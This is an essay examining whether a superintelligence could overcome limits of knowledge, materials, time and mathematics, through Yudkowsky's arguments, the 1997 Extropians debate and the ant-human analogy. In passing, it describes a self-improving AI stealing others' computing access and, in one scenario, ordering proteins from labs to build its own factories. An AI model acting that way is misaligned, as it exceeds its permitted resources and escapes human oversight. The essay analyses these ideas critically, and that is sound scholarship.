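# Can greater intelligence overcome resource limits? The argument for superintelligence and the comparison with ants

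## The claim, the analogy and the kinds of limit

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to move people beyond their present biology, hold that such a mind would solve problems that now look impossible for lack of materials, energy, knowledge or time. They often argue by analogy with ants. Ants cannot make a vaccine or put a satellite into orbit, however many there are and however hard they work, but humans do both. If a superintelligence were as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants, it would routinely do some things that humans now think impossible. Hal Finney, writing on the Extropians email list (1998), where transhumanists debated the idea, called the insect version of the analogy attractive and then pointed out flaws in it.

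How much a superintelligence could do, and how soon, depends on whether the claim is right. If enough intelligence can overcome nearly any present obstacle, a superintelligence could produce new cures, weapons and machines within weeks. If experiments, factories and raw materials limit the pace, it would change the world over years or decades, and people would have time to notice and respond.

The question has lately become less remote. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic forecasts that, by the end of 2028, there will more likely than not be an AI system that can build a better version of itself with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) lists great gains in science and healthcare among the possible results, along with a higher risk of humans losing control over AI. Even people who study the question closely disagree about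 whether limits would slow such a system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks a shortage of computing power might slow self-improvement only in its late stages. Epoch AI, another research group, replies that thinking and computing power may be complements, so that more of one does little without more of the other.

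### What the words mean

In this debate, intelligence has a narrow meaning. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This skill can serve any goal, and one of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island. The definition excludes physical strength, money, laboratories and any facts the mind has not yet learned, so it is an open question how far intelligence can make up for a shortage of them.

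In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses an idea from economics to ask how far greater intelligence can overcome resource limits. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots don't help once the planes run out. We can ask the same kind of question about the returns to intelligence on a task, which are how much more gets done if we apply more intelligence to it and keep everything else fixed.

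The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom (1998), whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. This excludes companies and the scientific community, which are not single intellects and do badly at things one person does easily, such as holding a conversation. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests a higher bar, an intelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Because this definition already contains the animal comparison, the comparison cannot also serve as evidence. The definition leaves open whether such a mind can exist and what the extra intelligence would let it do. Chalmers also acknowledges that he assumes a single measure of intelligence that applies to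 any system. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) criticizes speakers who use animal comparisons before explaining what intelligence is, or which capacities would give a machine the kind of power over people that the comparisons imply.

The idea that machines might reach this level by designing better machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than humans can, its successor could do better again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000, but he declined to guess what principles later ones would be built on.

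The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made that last thought central to his own view. The singularity, a term he had introduced in 1983, is the supposed point at which smarter-than-human minds make technical change too fast or too strange for humans to foresee. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, in which a human-like mind merely runs faster, from strong superhumanity, in which the mind is of a better kind. The ant analogy is a claim about the strong form. Vinge suggests that however much a dog's mind were sped up, a thousand years of dog life might never add up to one human insight.

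Some versions of the singularity combine gains in speed and intelligence. Chalmers supposes that machines of just above human level need two years to design successors that are twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The successors do the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, their own successors do it in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that physical law rules this out, but he thinks the process might still go far beyond human capacity. The sum also depends on every part of the cycle speeding up together. If each round includes a fixed wait of three months, perhaps for making new chips, ten rounds take about six and a half years instead of just under four, and a hundred take about 29.

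### Four kinds of limit

A fixed wait is only one sort of obstacle, and greater intelligence bears differently on others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contains a list of limits on any superintelligence, and Amodei has one of his own. With some regrouping they come to four kinds:

- Missing knowledge: particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Materials and energy: the solar system has one star, and anything confined to it must live on that star's output.
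- Time for experiments, growth and construction: a study of how a treatment affects people in the long run can take decades.
- Mathematical difficulty: no procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether the program will ever stop.

In practice, these kinds of limit overlap. The physicists could get their data from a bigger accelerator, but that would take materials and years to build. A cure for cancer may need many experiments in sequence, each depending on the one before, so the missing knowledge would also take time to get. Predicting the motion of three bodies under gravity combines missing knowledge with mathematical difficulty, because nobody can measure their positions exactly and small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Amodei expects that even an extremely powerful AI could predict such a system only slightly further ahead than present computers can. However,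 *From AGI to ASI* notes that many mathematical limits are worst-case bounds, and an approximate answer that is good enough may need far less computation.

Amodei also counts laws, habits and governments among the limits on intelligence. These are a separate kind of limit, because they restrain only a mind that respects them or that people can stop.

### Apparent and hard limits

An apparent limit holds only because nobody yet knows a way around it, whereas a hard limit follows from physical law or mathematical proof and holds for every mind.

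Computing faces both the limits of particular technologies and the limits that physical law places on any technology. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the silicon technology of the day would reach its physical limit in about 2007. He did not expect computing to stop there, since it had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He contrasted that limit with the Bekenstein bound, a cap on the information that a given volume with a given energy can hold. The speed of light sets another limit, because a civilisation that spreads through space no faster than light reaches a volume that grows at most as the cube of time. Computing power that doubles every year or two grows exponentially, so it would eventually outgrow that volume. Unless physicists discover new laws, the doubling must end at some point, whoever designs the chips.

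*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sorts the limits on machine intelligence in a similar way. Silicon chips and neural networks each have a limit, which a different kind of chip or algorithm might pass. A higher limit is the most intelligence that a given stock of matter and energy can support. The highest is a limit on intelligence itself, because even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Growth could stall at any of these limits. People who imagine it ending only at the highest one tend to treat the result as all-knowing.

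A single obstacle often contains both an apparent limit and a hard one, as the optical microscope shows. In 1873 Ernst Abbe published an equation for the finest detail a microscope can resolve, roughly half the wavelength of the light, or 0.2 micrometres. For most of the twentieth century scientists concluded that they would never see single proteins with light. The Nobel Prize's *How the optical microscope became a nanoscope* (2014) explains how two methods proved them wrong. Stefan Hell's method makes all the fluorescent molecules in a spot glow, then uses a ring-shaped laser beam to darken all except those in a tiny volume at the centre. Moving that volume across the sample builds up the picture. Eric Betzig's method lights a few molecules at a time, nearly all more than 0.2 micrometres apart, so that the microscope can locate each one precisely. A computer then overlays many such images.

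Abbe's equation still holds, according to Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014). Two molecules within 0.2 micrometres of each other still blur into one if they glow at the same time, and this part of the obstacle is hard. The apparent part was the conclusion that nobody could see anything smaller, which rested on the unstated assumption that everything in view glows at once.

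The limits on the energy efficiency of computing are mixed in the same way. Landauer's limit is the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take, and at room temperature it allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, assumes ten erasures for each arithmetical operation. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, some three million times the 10¹³ or so that present chips achieve. Present kinds of chip could improve perhaps 200-fold, so most of the gap lies beyond an apparent limit. The ceiling applies only to operations that erase information, so a reversible computer, which erases nothing, might exceed it.

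A claim that something is impossible therefore depends on the conditions attached to it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could become confident that most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes cannot be bypassed. The question is fair, but a lack of proof that they cannot be bypassed does not show that they can, let alone that thinking harder would reveal how.

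### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that a superintelligence would "overcome" a limit can mean that it would find a better solution within the limit, find a way round it, or remove it. In microscopy, a better solution is a finer lens that comes closer to the limit of 0.2 micrometres. Hell and Betzig found a way round the limit. Nobody has removed it, which would mean making Abbe's equation false.

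The three need very different support. Better solutions within a limit are the least controversial. Even *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which is sceptical of an all-powerful superintelligence, grants that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. A way round a limit needs more support, because the route has to exist and someone has to find it and then build it. Hell published his idea in 1994 and showed that it worked in 2000. Betzig published his in 1995 and demonstrated it in 2006, after he had come across proteins he could switch on with light. It is hard to say how much a better mind would have shortened these delays, since they were partly due to laboratory work and partly to Betzig's absence from research.

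By definition, no mind can remove a hard limit. "Removing" an apparent limit means discovering that it never held in general, which is the same as finding a way round it. Careful advocates claim no more than this. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, calls human brain power arguably the main constraint on the development of civilisation, and notes that it is not permanently fixed, unlike the speed of light. He expects a superintelligence to quickly develop all sorts of technologies that are "theoretically possible", which excludes any that would break a hard limit. The remaining disagreement is about how many present obstacles have a way round them, and how quickly a superintelligence could develop the technologies to get past them.

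Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the singularity, gives the boldest answer. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he expects minds that work with concepts human brains cannot hold and that would find solutions humans cannot see. Others reply that humans already have universality, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation or grasp any explanation, so no mind could be as far above them as they are above ants. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that thought alone can solve problems "thinkism", and rejects it because experiments take time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the obstacle is data, which people must gather with instruments and physical effort however much computing power an AI has. Amodei takes a middle position, expecting other factors to limit intelligence at first and intelligence to get around most of them later. Some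 critics emphasize the hard limits set by physics and mathematics, which no amount of intelligence can change. Some of those who worry about catastrophe think an AI could cause one without overcoming any limit, by means that humans already know to be possible.

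## The case that a smart enough mind finds a way round present limits

Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*, the source of the boldest form of the claim. He announced it to the Extropians list in a 1996 message, *Sites*, and described it there as an attempt to emphasize "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He later revised the essay, and a reader commenting on *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications* could find no version older than an update from 2000. The best guide to the original argument is a message from December 1996 in which he quoted the essay's main definitions.

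### What makes a problem hard

Yudkowsky defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. All four depend on the mind's "semantic primitives", the ideas it grasps in a single step, and on the larger structures it can build from them. A child learning to read has to assemble each word from its letters, while a practised reader takes in whole words and can think about the argument. On Yudkowsky's account, a smarter mind has larger primitives, so it can work out more in the same number of steps.

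He compared the gap between what is obvious and what is obvious only in retrospect to the gap between P and NP, two classes of problem in computer science. A computer can quickly solve any problem in P. For a problem in NP, it can quickly check a proposed answer, but finding one may take far longer. Similarly, a person may need an hour to solve a sudoku but only a minute to check the solution. Many inventions also look simple once they have been made, and a smarter mind might go straight to answers that humans can only recognise afterwards.

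Yudkowsky calls a large jump of this kind a "Perceptual Transcend". After it, anything the mind could previously have understood is obvious in retrospect, and anything it could previously have invented is simply obvious. This happens when the complex structures of thought in one generation of minds become the basic elements of thought in the next. A mind one such step above humans would perceive all of human knowledge in a single flash, as people perceive a picture. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, because a machine could automate each complex idea until it worked as a simple one. He left open whether such a mind would also have new kinds of thought, and he admitted thinking of the concept in about thirty seconds.

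The essay is best known for the line that there are "no hard problems", only problems that are hard to a certain level of intelligence. This is partly right, because difficulty depends on who is trying to solve the problem as well as on the problem itself. Long division is hard for most six-year-olds and easy for most adults. When every human finds a problem impossible, the reason may be the limits of human minds.

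However, the line can mean either that each problem would be easy for some possible mind, or that a single possible mind would find them all easy. The second claim is stronger and doesn't follow from the first, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening them all. People who expect a single superintelligence to deal with disease, energy and spaceflight need something close to the stronger claim. Even the weaker claim needs exceptions, because some problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop, have no solution.

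A Perceptual Transcend would also leave some obstacles in place. By definition, it makes easy what the earlier mind could already comprehend or invent, but it adds no new observations. If nobody has collected the data needed to settle a question in particle physics, a mind that sees all of human knowledge at once would still lack that data. It would, however, see every connection between the facts people have collected, which could be very useful because no scientist can read more than a small part of what others have published.

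### The exchange of October 1997

The Extropians list argued about limits directly in the following year. Ramez Naam (1997), in *Constraints on the "singularity"*, objected to the word "singularity" itself. A simple projection of computing power might shoot up towards infinity, he wrote, but the processes behind it are subject to constraints that could flatten the curve. Naam, who was then at Microsoft, suggested three:

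- Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, limits how precisely anyone can build. Chips had improved mainly because manufacturers made their parts smaller.
- The speed of light limits how fast a superintelligence can expand, and how fast signals can cross its own "brain".
- Chaos, the sensitivity of some systems to tiny changes, might make it impossible to design molecular machines that assemble complex objects, except by trial and error.

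Naam granted that future physics might remove any of these limits. He wanted to know how severe they were and where growth would level off if they held. In a later message he asked for numbers: the most computing a given volume can do before its matter collapses into a black hole, the most the whole universe can do, and the time a superintelligence from Earth would need to fill the galaxy.

That night Yudkowsky answered with what he called a "Continuing Challenge". Anyone who wanted to place a physical constraint on the "Powers", meaning superintelligences, "must first place it on me". His reasoning seems to be that if a human can already imagine a way around a constraint, a far smarter mind will surely have one. He then tried to refute Naam's proposed constraints one by one.

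Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, replied the next day. He thought the exercise was useful only if Yudkowsky used known physics, or likely extrapolations from it that he labeled as extrapolations. Otherwise Yudkowsky could always win by invoking angels or "unobtainium".

Yudkowsky proposed negative matter as a way round the limit on density. Mixed with ordinary matter, it would allow any amount of computing material in a given volume with a total mass of zero, so nothing would collapse. Sandberg replied that negative matter implies negative energy, and that if states of negative energy existed, empty space would decay into them, because physical systems tend towards lower energy. He added that the energy conditions of general relativity appear to forbid negative energy outside special cases. This second objection is weaker, because those conditions are assumptions that physicists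 add to the theory.

Yudkowsky described the computing power of the universe as "infinite". He wrote that some physical processes can't be simulated on any ordinary computer, and that even the others involve real numbers, which have infinitely many decimal places. A clever being might use that detail to do calculations of any complexity in a fixed time. Sandberg asked him to name the processes and pointed out that quantum mechanics seems to rule out the use of numbers with unlimited precision.

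Yudkowsky claimed that general relativity makes the speed of light "fundamentally arbitrary", so superintelligences could fill the universe in no time and finish before they started. Sandberg replied that the theory's equations keep the speed of light constant at every location. They do allow some strange universes in which a traveller could reach any place and time, but there is no reason to think we live in one.

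Yudkowsky wrote only that one being's chaos is another's order. Sandberg also doubted that chaos was a constraint, but he gave a reason others could check. The published designs for molecular machines by Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle looked rigid to him, and a rigid machine does not magnify small errors. If he was right, Naam's third obstacle was only apparent, and human intelligence was enough to see this.

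Sandberg had the stronger argument about physics, but he did not conclude that a superintelligence would change little. He wrote that if Vinge was right about accelerating growth, the curve would rise ever faster and then suddenly go flat when it reached the limits set by physics. Such a limit could still allow enormous change before growth reached it.

Yudkowsky then restated his position in a passage that Naam quoted in his reply. He said that people who believe in unbreakable limits think certain feats are impossible in the same sense that two even numbers cannot add up to an odd one. He claimed that the known laws of physics do not show this, and that his critics could only call the feats impractical. In his view, the critics were saying that something possible was out of reach because they could not think of a way to do it.

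Naam called this a straw man, because he had said from the start that a future being might see past the apparent limits. He objected to using that possibility to end the discussion. He wanted people to apply their limited intellects to the future and learn at least something about it, instead of repeating that "some smarter future being" would work everything out.

### The missing premise

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the bold claim looks like this:

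1. Whether a problem looks impossible depends partly on the mind that faces it.
2. Human beliefs about limits rest on present knowledge, which may be wrong or incomplete.
3. So any present limit may have a way round it that humans cannot see.
4. A smart enough mind can see ways round limits that humans cannot see.
5. Therefore, a smart enough mind would find a way round any present limit.

The conclusion does not follow, because a mind can only find a way that exists. The argument also has to assume that every present limit has a way round it, and Yudkowsky's answers to Naam don't establish this. "We know no way" describes what humans know, which would be the same whether or not a way existed.

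The gap is easy to miss because "possible" can mean either that nobody has ruled something out or that the laws of nature allow it. In 1997 nobody could rule out negative matter with the certainty of arithmetic, but this doesn't show that nature allows it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), is more careful about the speed of light. He calls getting round it "highly speculative", and expects a future civilisation to exploit exceptions to the limit if there are any.

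We can repair the argument by applying it to one limit at a time. For each limit, we would need reasons to think that a way round it exists, and that the mind could find and build it with the information and resources it can get, as Hell and Betzig did in microscopy. We have no good evidence that any way to travel faster than light exists.

Human failure to find a way round a limit is some evidence that none exists, but how strong it is depends on how well humans search. Suppose we start by giving a 50 per cent chance that there is a way. If people would by now have had a 60 per cent chance of finding any way that existed, their failure lowers the probability to about 29 per cent. If they would have had only a 5 per cent chance, it falls only to about 49 per cent. Someone who thinks humans are very dim compared with other possible minds can therefore reasonably discount their failures. But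 this only keeps the probability near its starting value, and we still need a reason to start with a high one.

The bold claim is also hard to test. If a very capable AI failed to get past some limit, a defender could always say that a smarter one would succeed. A mathematical proof of impossibility would meet Yudkowsky's standard, and such proofs exist, so the claim is false if it covers every problem. But no law of physics can meet that standard, because physical laws rest on observation and might always need revision. To be testable, the claim would need to be about a specific limit, a given level of intelligence, and a set amount of time and materials.

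Yudkowsky's confidence is also hard to reconcile with his view that superintelligences are incomprehensible. He told Naam that a human predicting a transhuman seemed as impossible as an abacus simulating a modern processor. If so, nobody can predict that a superintelligence will overcome every limit. Sandberg accepted this consequence, writing that with a sufficiently advanced hypothetical technology and "a lot of handwaving" you can probably get round any law of nature, but there is little anyone can say about it.

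On his website, Yudkowsky later called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes the essay and the challenge, although he did not say which of their arguments he had given up. He still believed that a smart enough AI could improve itself until it was far more capable than a human.

### From unlimited power to rates of return

One of the obsolete works, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), already contains a more cautious approach. It describes a self-improving AI by its intelligence, the efficiency of its program and its "power", meaning the computing hardware it can use. Power and efficiency together determine intelligence. Greater intelligence allows the AI to improve its program's efficiency, which raises its intelligence again. In the short term, its power is fixed or capped, even if the cap is the entire internet.

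Whether this process takes off depends on how much each gain adds to the next. In the simplest case, every gain in intelligence produces a further gain *r* times as large. A first gain of 1 then grows to 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. The total levels off at twice the first gain if *r* is 0.5, and at ten times if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something changes *r*.

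Yudkowsky expected an AI to get stuck for a time, until it understood its own architecture, and then to pass human level quickly. But he took seriously the doubts of Max More, another transhumanist, about a quick jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. Yudkowsky noted that humans all have roughly the same intelligence, and that this might indicate a bottleneck that stops other minds too. He also allowed for "sharp and absolute limits to intelligence", though he thought them unlikely and saw no arguments for them.

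Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asks how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are. An AI reinvests when it uses its mental work to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds, which can then do the same. The paper quotes a 2010 survey in which Sandberg noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Yudkowsky wants each side to state its assumptions about returns precisely enough for historical evidence to refute some of them, though he doesn't claim to supply a complete model himself.

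He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so his team inserted neutron-absorbing rods and then pulled one out in small steps. With *k* at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down.

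The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, as fragments of the split atoms decayed. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released at once had alone brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The pace of growth therefore depends on the generation time as well as the return. An AI might rewrite its own software very quickly, but a new chip factory would take years.

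Yudkowsky uses the reactor to sort the possible outcomes into three groups, not as evidence that minds behave the same way.

In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. The argument is that steady performance gains on most interesting computing tasks require exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only about log(*w*), and reinvesting this adds almost nothing. If *w* is a million units, the first return is about 13.8 units (using natural logarithms), and adding those to the original million raises the next return by only about 0.00001. In this scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann do only a little more than one, and chip makers stop building new factories because faster chips achieve so little.

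In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI gradually speeds up this growth, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

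In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the improvements come quickly. The AI first rewrites its software or acquires much more hardware. Once it is smart enough to predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, and then faster processors. The AI still has to wait for physical work in this scenario, but Yudkowsky assumes that a few short waits, at laboratories that already exist, would be enough.

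Since 2013, AI developers have often had to multiply their computing power to get steady improvements, much as the argument for a fizzle suggests. But the predicted stagnation has not followed. AI now does a good deal of skilled work, and companies are buying chips on a huge scale. Protein folding went differently from the explosion scenario, because it did not require a general superintelligence. By 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised AI trained on structures measured in laboratories, could predict the shapes of most single proteins.

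Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each improvement in intelligence were far harder than the last. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, he warns that the growth of the brain does not directly measure how intelligence increases with brain size. The growth shows that extra brain tissue became more worthwhile for survival, presumably because evolution had found better ways to wire it. Evolution works very differently from an engineer redesigning a mind, so the returns could differ widely.

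The paper keeps one strong idea from the earlier work, which is that an intelligent agent reacts to obstacles. A heap of uranium will not push a control rod back out, but an AI short of computing power might look for cheaper computers, write a program that needs fewer, or steal access to other people's. Economists routinely assume that rational agents look for such substitutes. A forecast that considers only the most obvious route to a goal will therefore tend to overestimate how much a shortage matters. But the search succeeds only if substitutes exist, and the paper leaves open how large the returns are.

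### What past "impossibilities" show

The best reason to expect a way round many present limits is that people have found ways round many earlier ones. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's reactor was running. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to determine it from starlight.

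Kurzweil generalizes from such cases. As a boy he read adventure stories in which the inventor Tom Swift Jr. thought his way out of every disaster, and he remains convinced that people can find an idea to solve any problem, including the great scientific ones. He thinks experts often miss this because they focus on today's difficulties and forget that they will have better tools.

One of his examples is the human genome. He writes that in 1990 sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and expected the rest to take a century or more. At a constant rate it would have taken 10,000 years, but if the amount transcribed each year doubles, the work is finished in the fourteenth year. Similarly, people in the mid-1980s did not expect much of the internet, which had a few tens of thousands of computers. It was doubling every year, which multiplies its size by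 about a thousand in a decade.

These cases show that confident experts can be badly wrong about what is feasible. They are weaker evidence of how often such experts are wrong, because people remember the predictions that failed. A list of twenty overturned claims of impossibility looks equally impressive whether experts made 25 such claims or 2,500. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* similarly complains that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked technologies that improve exponentially and left out the many that don't. A fair test would collect claims of impossibility from some past date, regardless of how they turned out, and count how many have since been proved wrong. Even that count would be incomplete, since others might be proved wrong later.

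The count should also include cases where learning more turned an open question into a hard limit. Before Einstein's 1905 work, physicists had no general reason to think that nothing could travel faster than light. Inventors tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and better physics explained why none could work.

Kurzweil's forecasts have had mixed results. His prediction that machines would pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s has held up well. He also expected that, in the same decade, nanotechnology-based devices would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. With three years of the decade left, nothing close to this exists. Two forecasts cannot settle much, but the one that depends on rearranging matter has fared worse.

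Ideas also did not overcome the past limits alone. Fermi's team built a reactor, which Rutherford's "moonshine" remark had seemed to rule out, after experimenters discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, but the team also had to gather tonnes of uranium and graphite. Kurzweil himself attributes part of the acceleration in computing to growing investment, as the industry went from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year. When knowledge, equipment and money increase together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

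Human brains hardly changed during any of this, so the record shows what minds of roughly constant ability achieved as they accumulated knowledge and tools. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to expect more from AI, since people made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He may be right, but inventors' intelligence has never risen sharply while everything else stayed the same. We therefore have to compare different species for evidence of what a large difference in intelligence does.

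## The comparison between ants and humans, and what ants can do

Ants and humans have the same sunlight, water and minerals on Earth. If a drought kills the plants around a nest, the ants can search further away or move the colony. People in the same place might dig a canal from the nearest river. The river is available to both species, but ants can't think of building a canal. Ants also tunnel past metal ores that people mine, and they live among the soil microbes that people use to make antibiotics.

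The strongest version of the ant analogy is about options that a less intelligent being cannot conceive of. An ant cannot want, picture or rule out a canal, because it cannot have the idea of one. If a superintelligence stood to humans as humans stand to ants, it would have options that humans have never considered. When people look for a way around a shortage of energy or materials and find nothing, they have checked only the ways that humans can think of.

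The comparison with ants fills part of the gap in Yudkowsky's bold claim by giving a reason to believe that there are ways around present limits. When minds far more intelligent than an ant's appeared on Earth, they found many ways around the limits ants face. However, this is a single case, and it doesn't tell us which of today's limits can be overcome. Humans also still share some limits with ants. Both need a source of energy, and neither can travel faster than light.

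### How ants came into the argument

Early versions of the comparison used other animals. Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees. It argues that animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such mental trials much faster still, and he thought the result would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from "the lower animals".

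Vinge never specified the size of the gap. In the Extropians discussion of September 1998, he wrote that the change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)", which are very different gaps. But his essay did at least propose a mechanism, in which fast trials in the mind replace slow trials in the world. People who use the ant analogy often leave this mechanism out.

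In July 1998, Hal Finney questioned the insect analogy, which suggests that humans have as little hope of understanding minds beyond the singularity as an insect has of understanding human society. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything and may be closer to robots. If so, their failure to understand humans is weak evidence about how well a creature that does understand things would cope with a smarter one.

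To make the comparison fair, Finney looked for something that insects can do. Their instincts contain a simple model of the world, which a butterfly uses to find flowers, avoid predators and respond to its own hunger. Finney concluded that this model predicts human behaviour reasonably well in the few terms it contains. The butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is the right response to someone trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people without predicting anything else about them. By the same reasoning, humans might correctly predict some of what a superintelligence does, in human terms, without understanding most of its thoughts.

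The correction is sound, but only partly reassuring. A butterfly's rule about large animals doesn't protect it from pesticide or a plough, because its model has no terms for them. But human models contain much more than an insect's, including well-tested laws of physics. Without knowing anything about a superintelligence's plans, we can predict in human terms that it will not create energy from nothing. Finney's argument therefore favours the view that people can say something about the limits even of minds they cannot follow.

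Robin Hanson drew a different lesson in his reply to Finney. He wrote that humans have little use for ants because nobody can offer a colony a cup of syrup for picking up the dust inside a chalk line. Ants could do the work but can't understand the offer, whereas humans could understand one from a superintelligence because they have language. Hanson thought that if a superintelligence had no use for people, the likely reason would be that they couldn't do the job or that something else did it more cheaply.

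Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl, defended the analogy by comparing insects with viroids, the tiny loops of RNA that infect plants. Insects perceive and represent vastly more than viroids, so he thought it presumptuous to assume that similar increases could not take a mind past humans. This undermines the idea that humans must be at the top of the scale, but it doesn't show how far the scale continues above them. Leitl also said that if he could understand a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, it wouldn't be one, or he would be its peer. That makes incomprehensibility part of the definition of superintelligence, so it can't count as evidence.

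Others on the list doubted that the gap would be so large. Damien Sullivan appealed to the universality of computation, and Gerhard Kessell-Haak thought chimpanzees were a better comparison than insects. Kessell-Haak found it hard to believe that the first generation beyond humans would be as far above them as they are above insects, though he was less sure about the second. Leitl answered that artificial species might pass through a generation in microseconds, so humans would have no chance to adapt. But even generations that fast would produce a large gap only if each one improved enough on the last.

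### Humans who work for ants

No human can give an example to support an argument about options that humans cannot imagine. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, avoids this problem by putting humans in the place of the superintelligence. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, imagines seven memoirs by humans who are "aligned" with ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts.

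In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never develop science, so when the ants start dying of a disease, the humans have no idea what to do. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, and they end up breeding them on vast farms to always have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

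The next three memoirs concern a fungus that the humans have learned to identify. In one, the humans must keep to their old tasks and study only in their spare time, and they watch the colonies collapse. In another, they are allowed only to give information, so they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In the third, they are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead sick ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

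The humans have more freedom in the last two memoirs. In one, they may do anything except alter the anthill, so they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting it. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at near light speed, and engineers start building spaceships.

The fungus memoirs give a concrete example of the claim about options. The humans could make the antifungal from materials they already have, using no exotic physics. The ants go without it only because they can't conceive of it. However, the story works because its readers already know that antifungals exist, but nobody knows whether there is a similar solution for ageing or fusion power that a superintelligence could find.

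Conitzer leaves open whether AI will stand to humans as humans stand to ants, and he devotes a section to reasons it might not. One is that a superintelligence might understand every subject only about as well as a gifted person could understand one of them after a lifetime's study. He doubts this because it requires that nothing important lies beyond what humans can learn, and he suggests that quantum physics may already be near that limit. People still have little intuitive grasp of it a century after its development, but that hasn't stopped them from calculating with it and using it to build lasers and computer chips.

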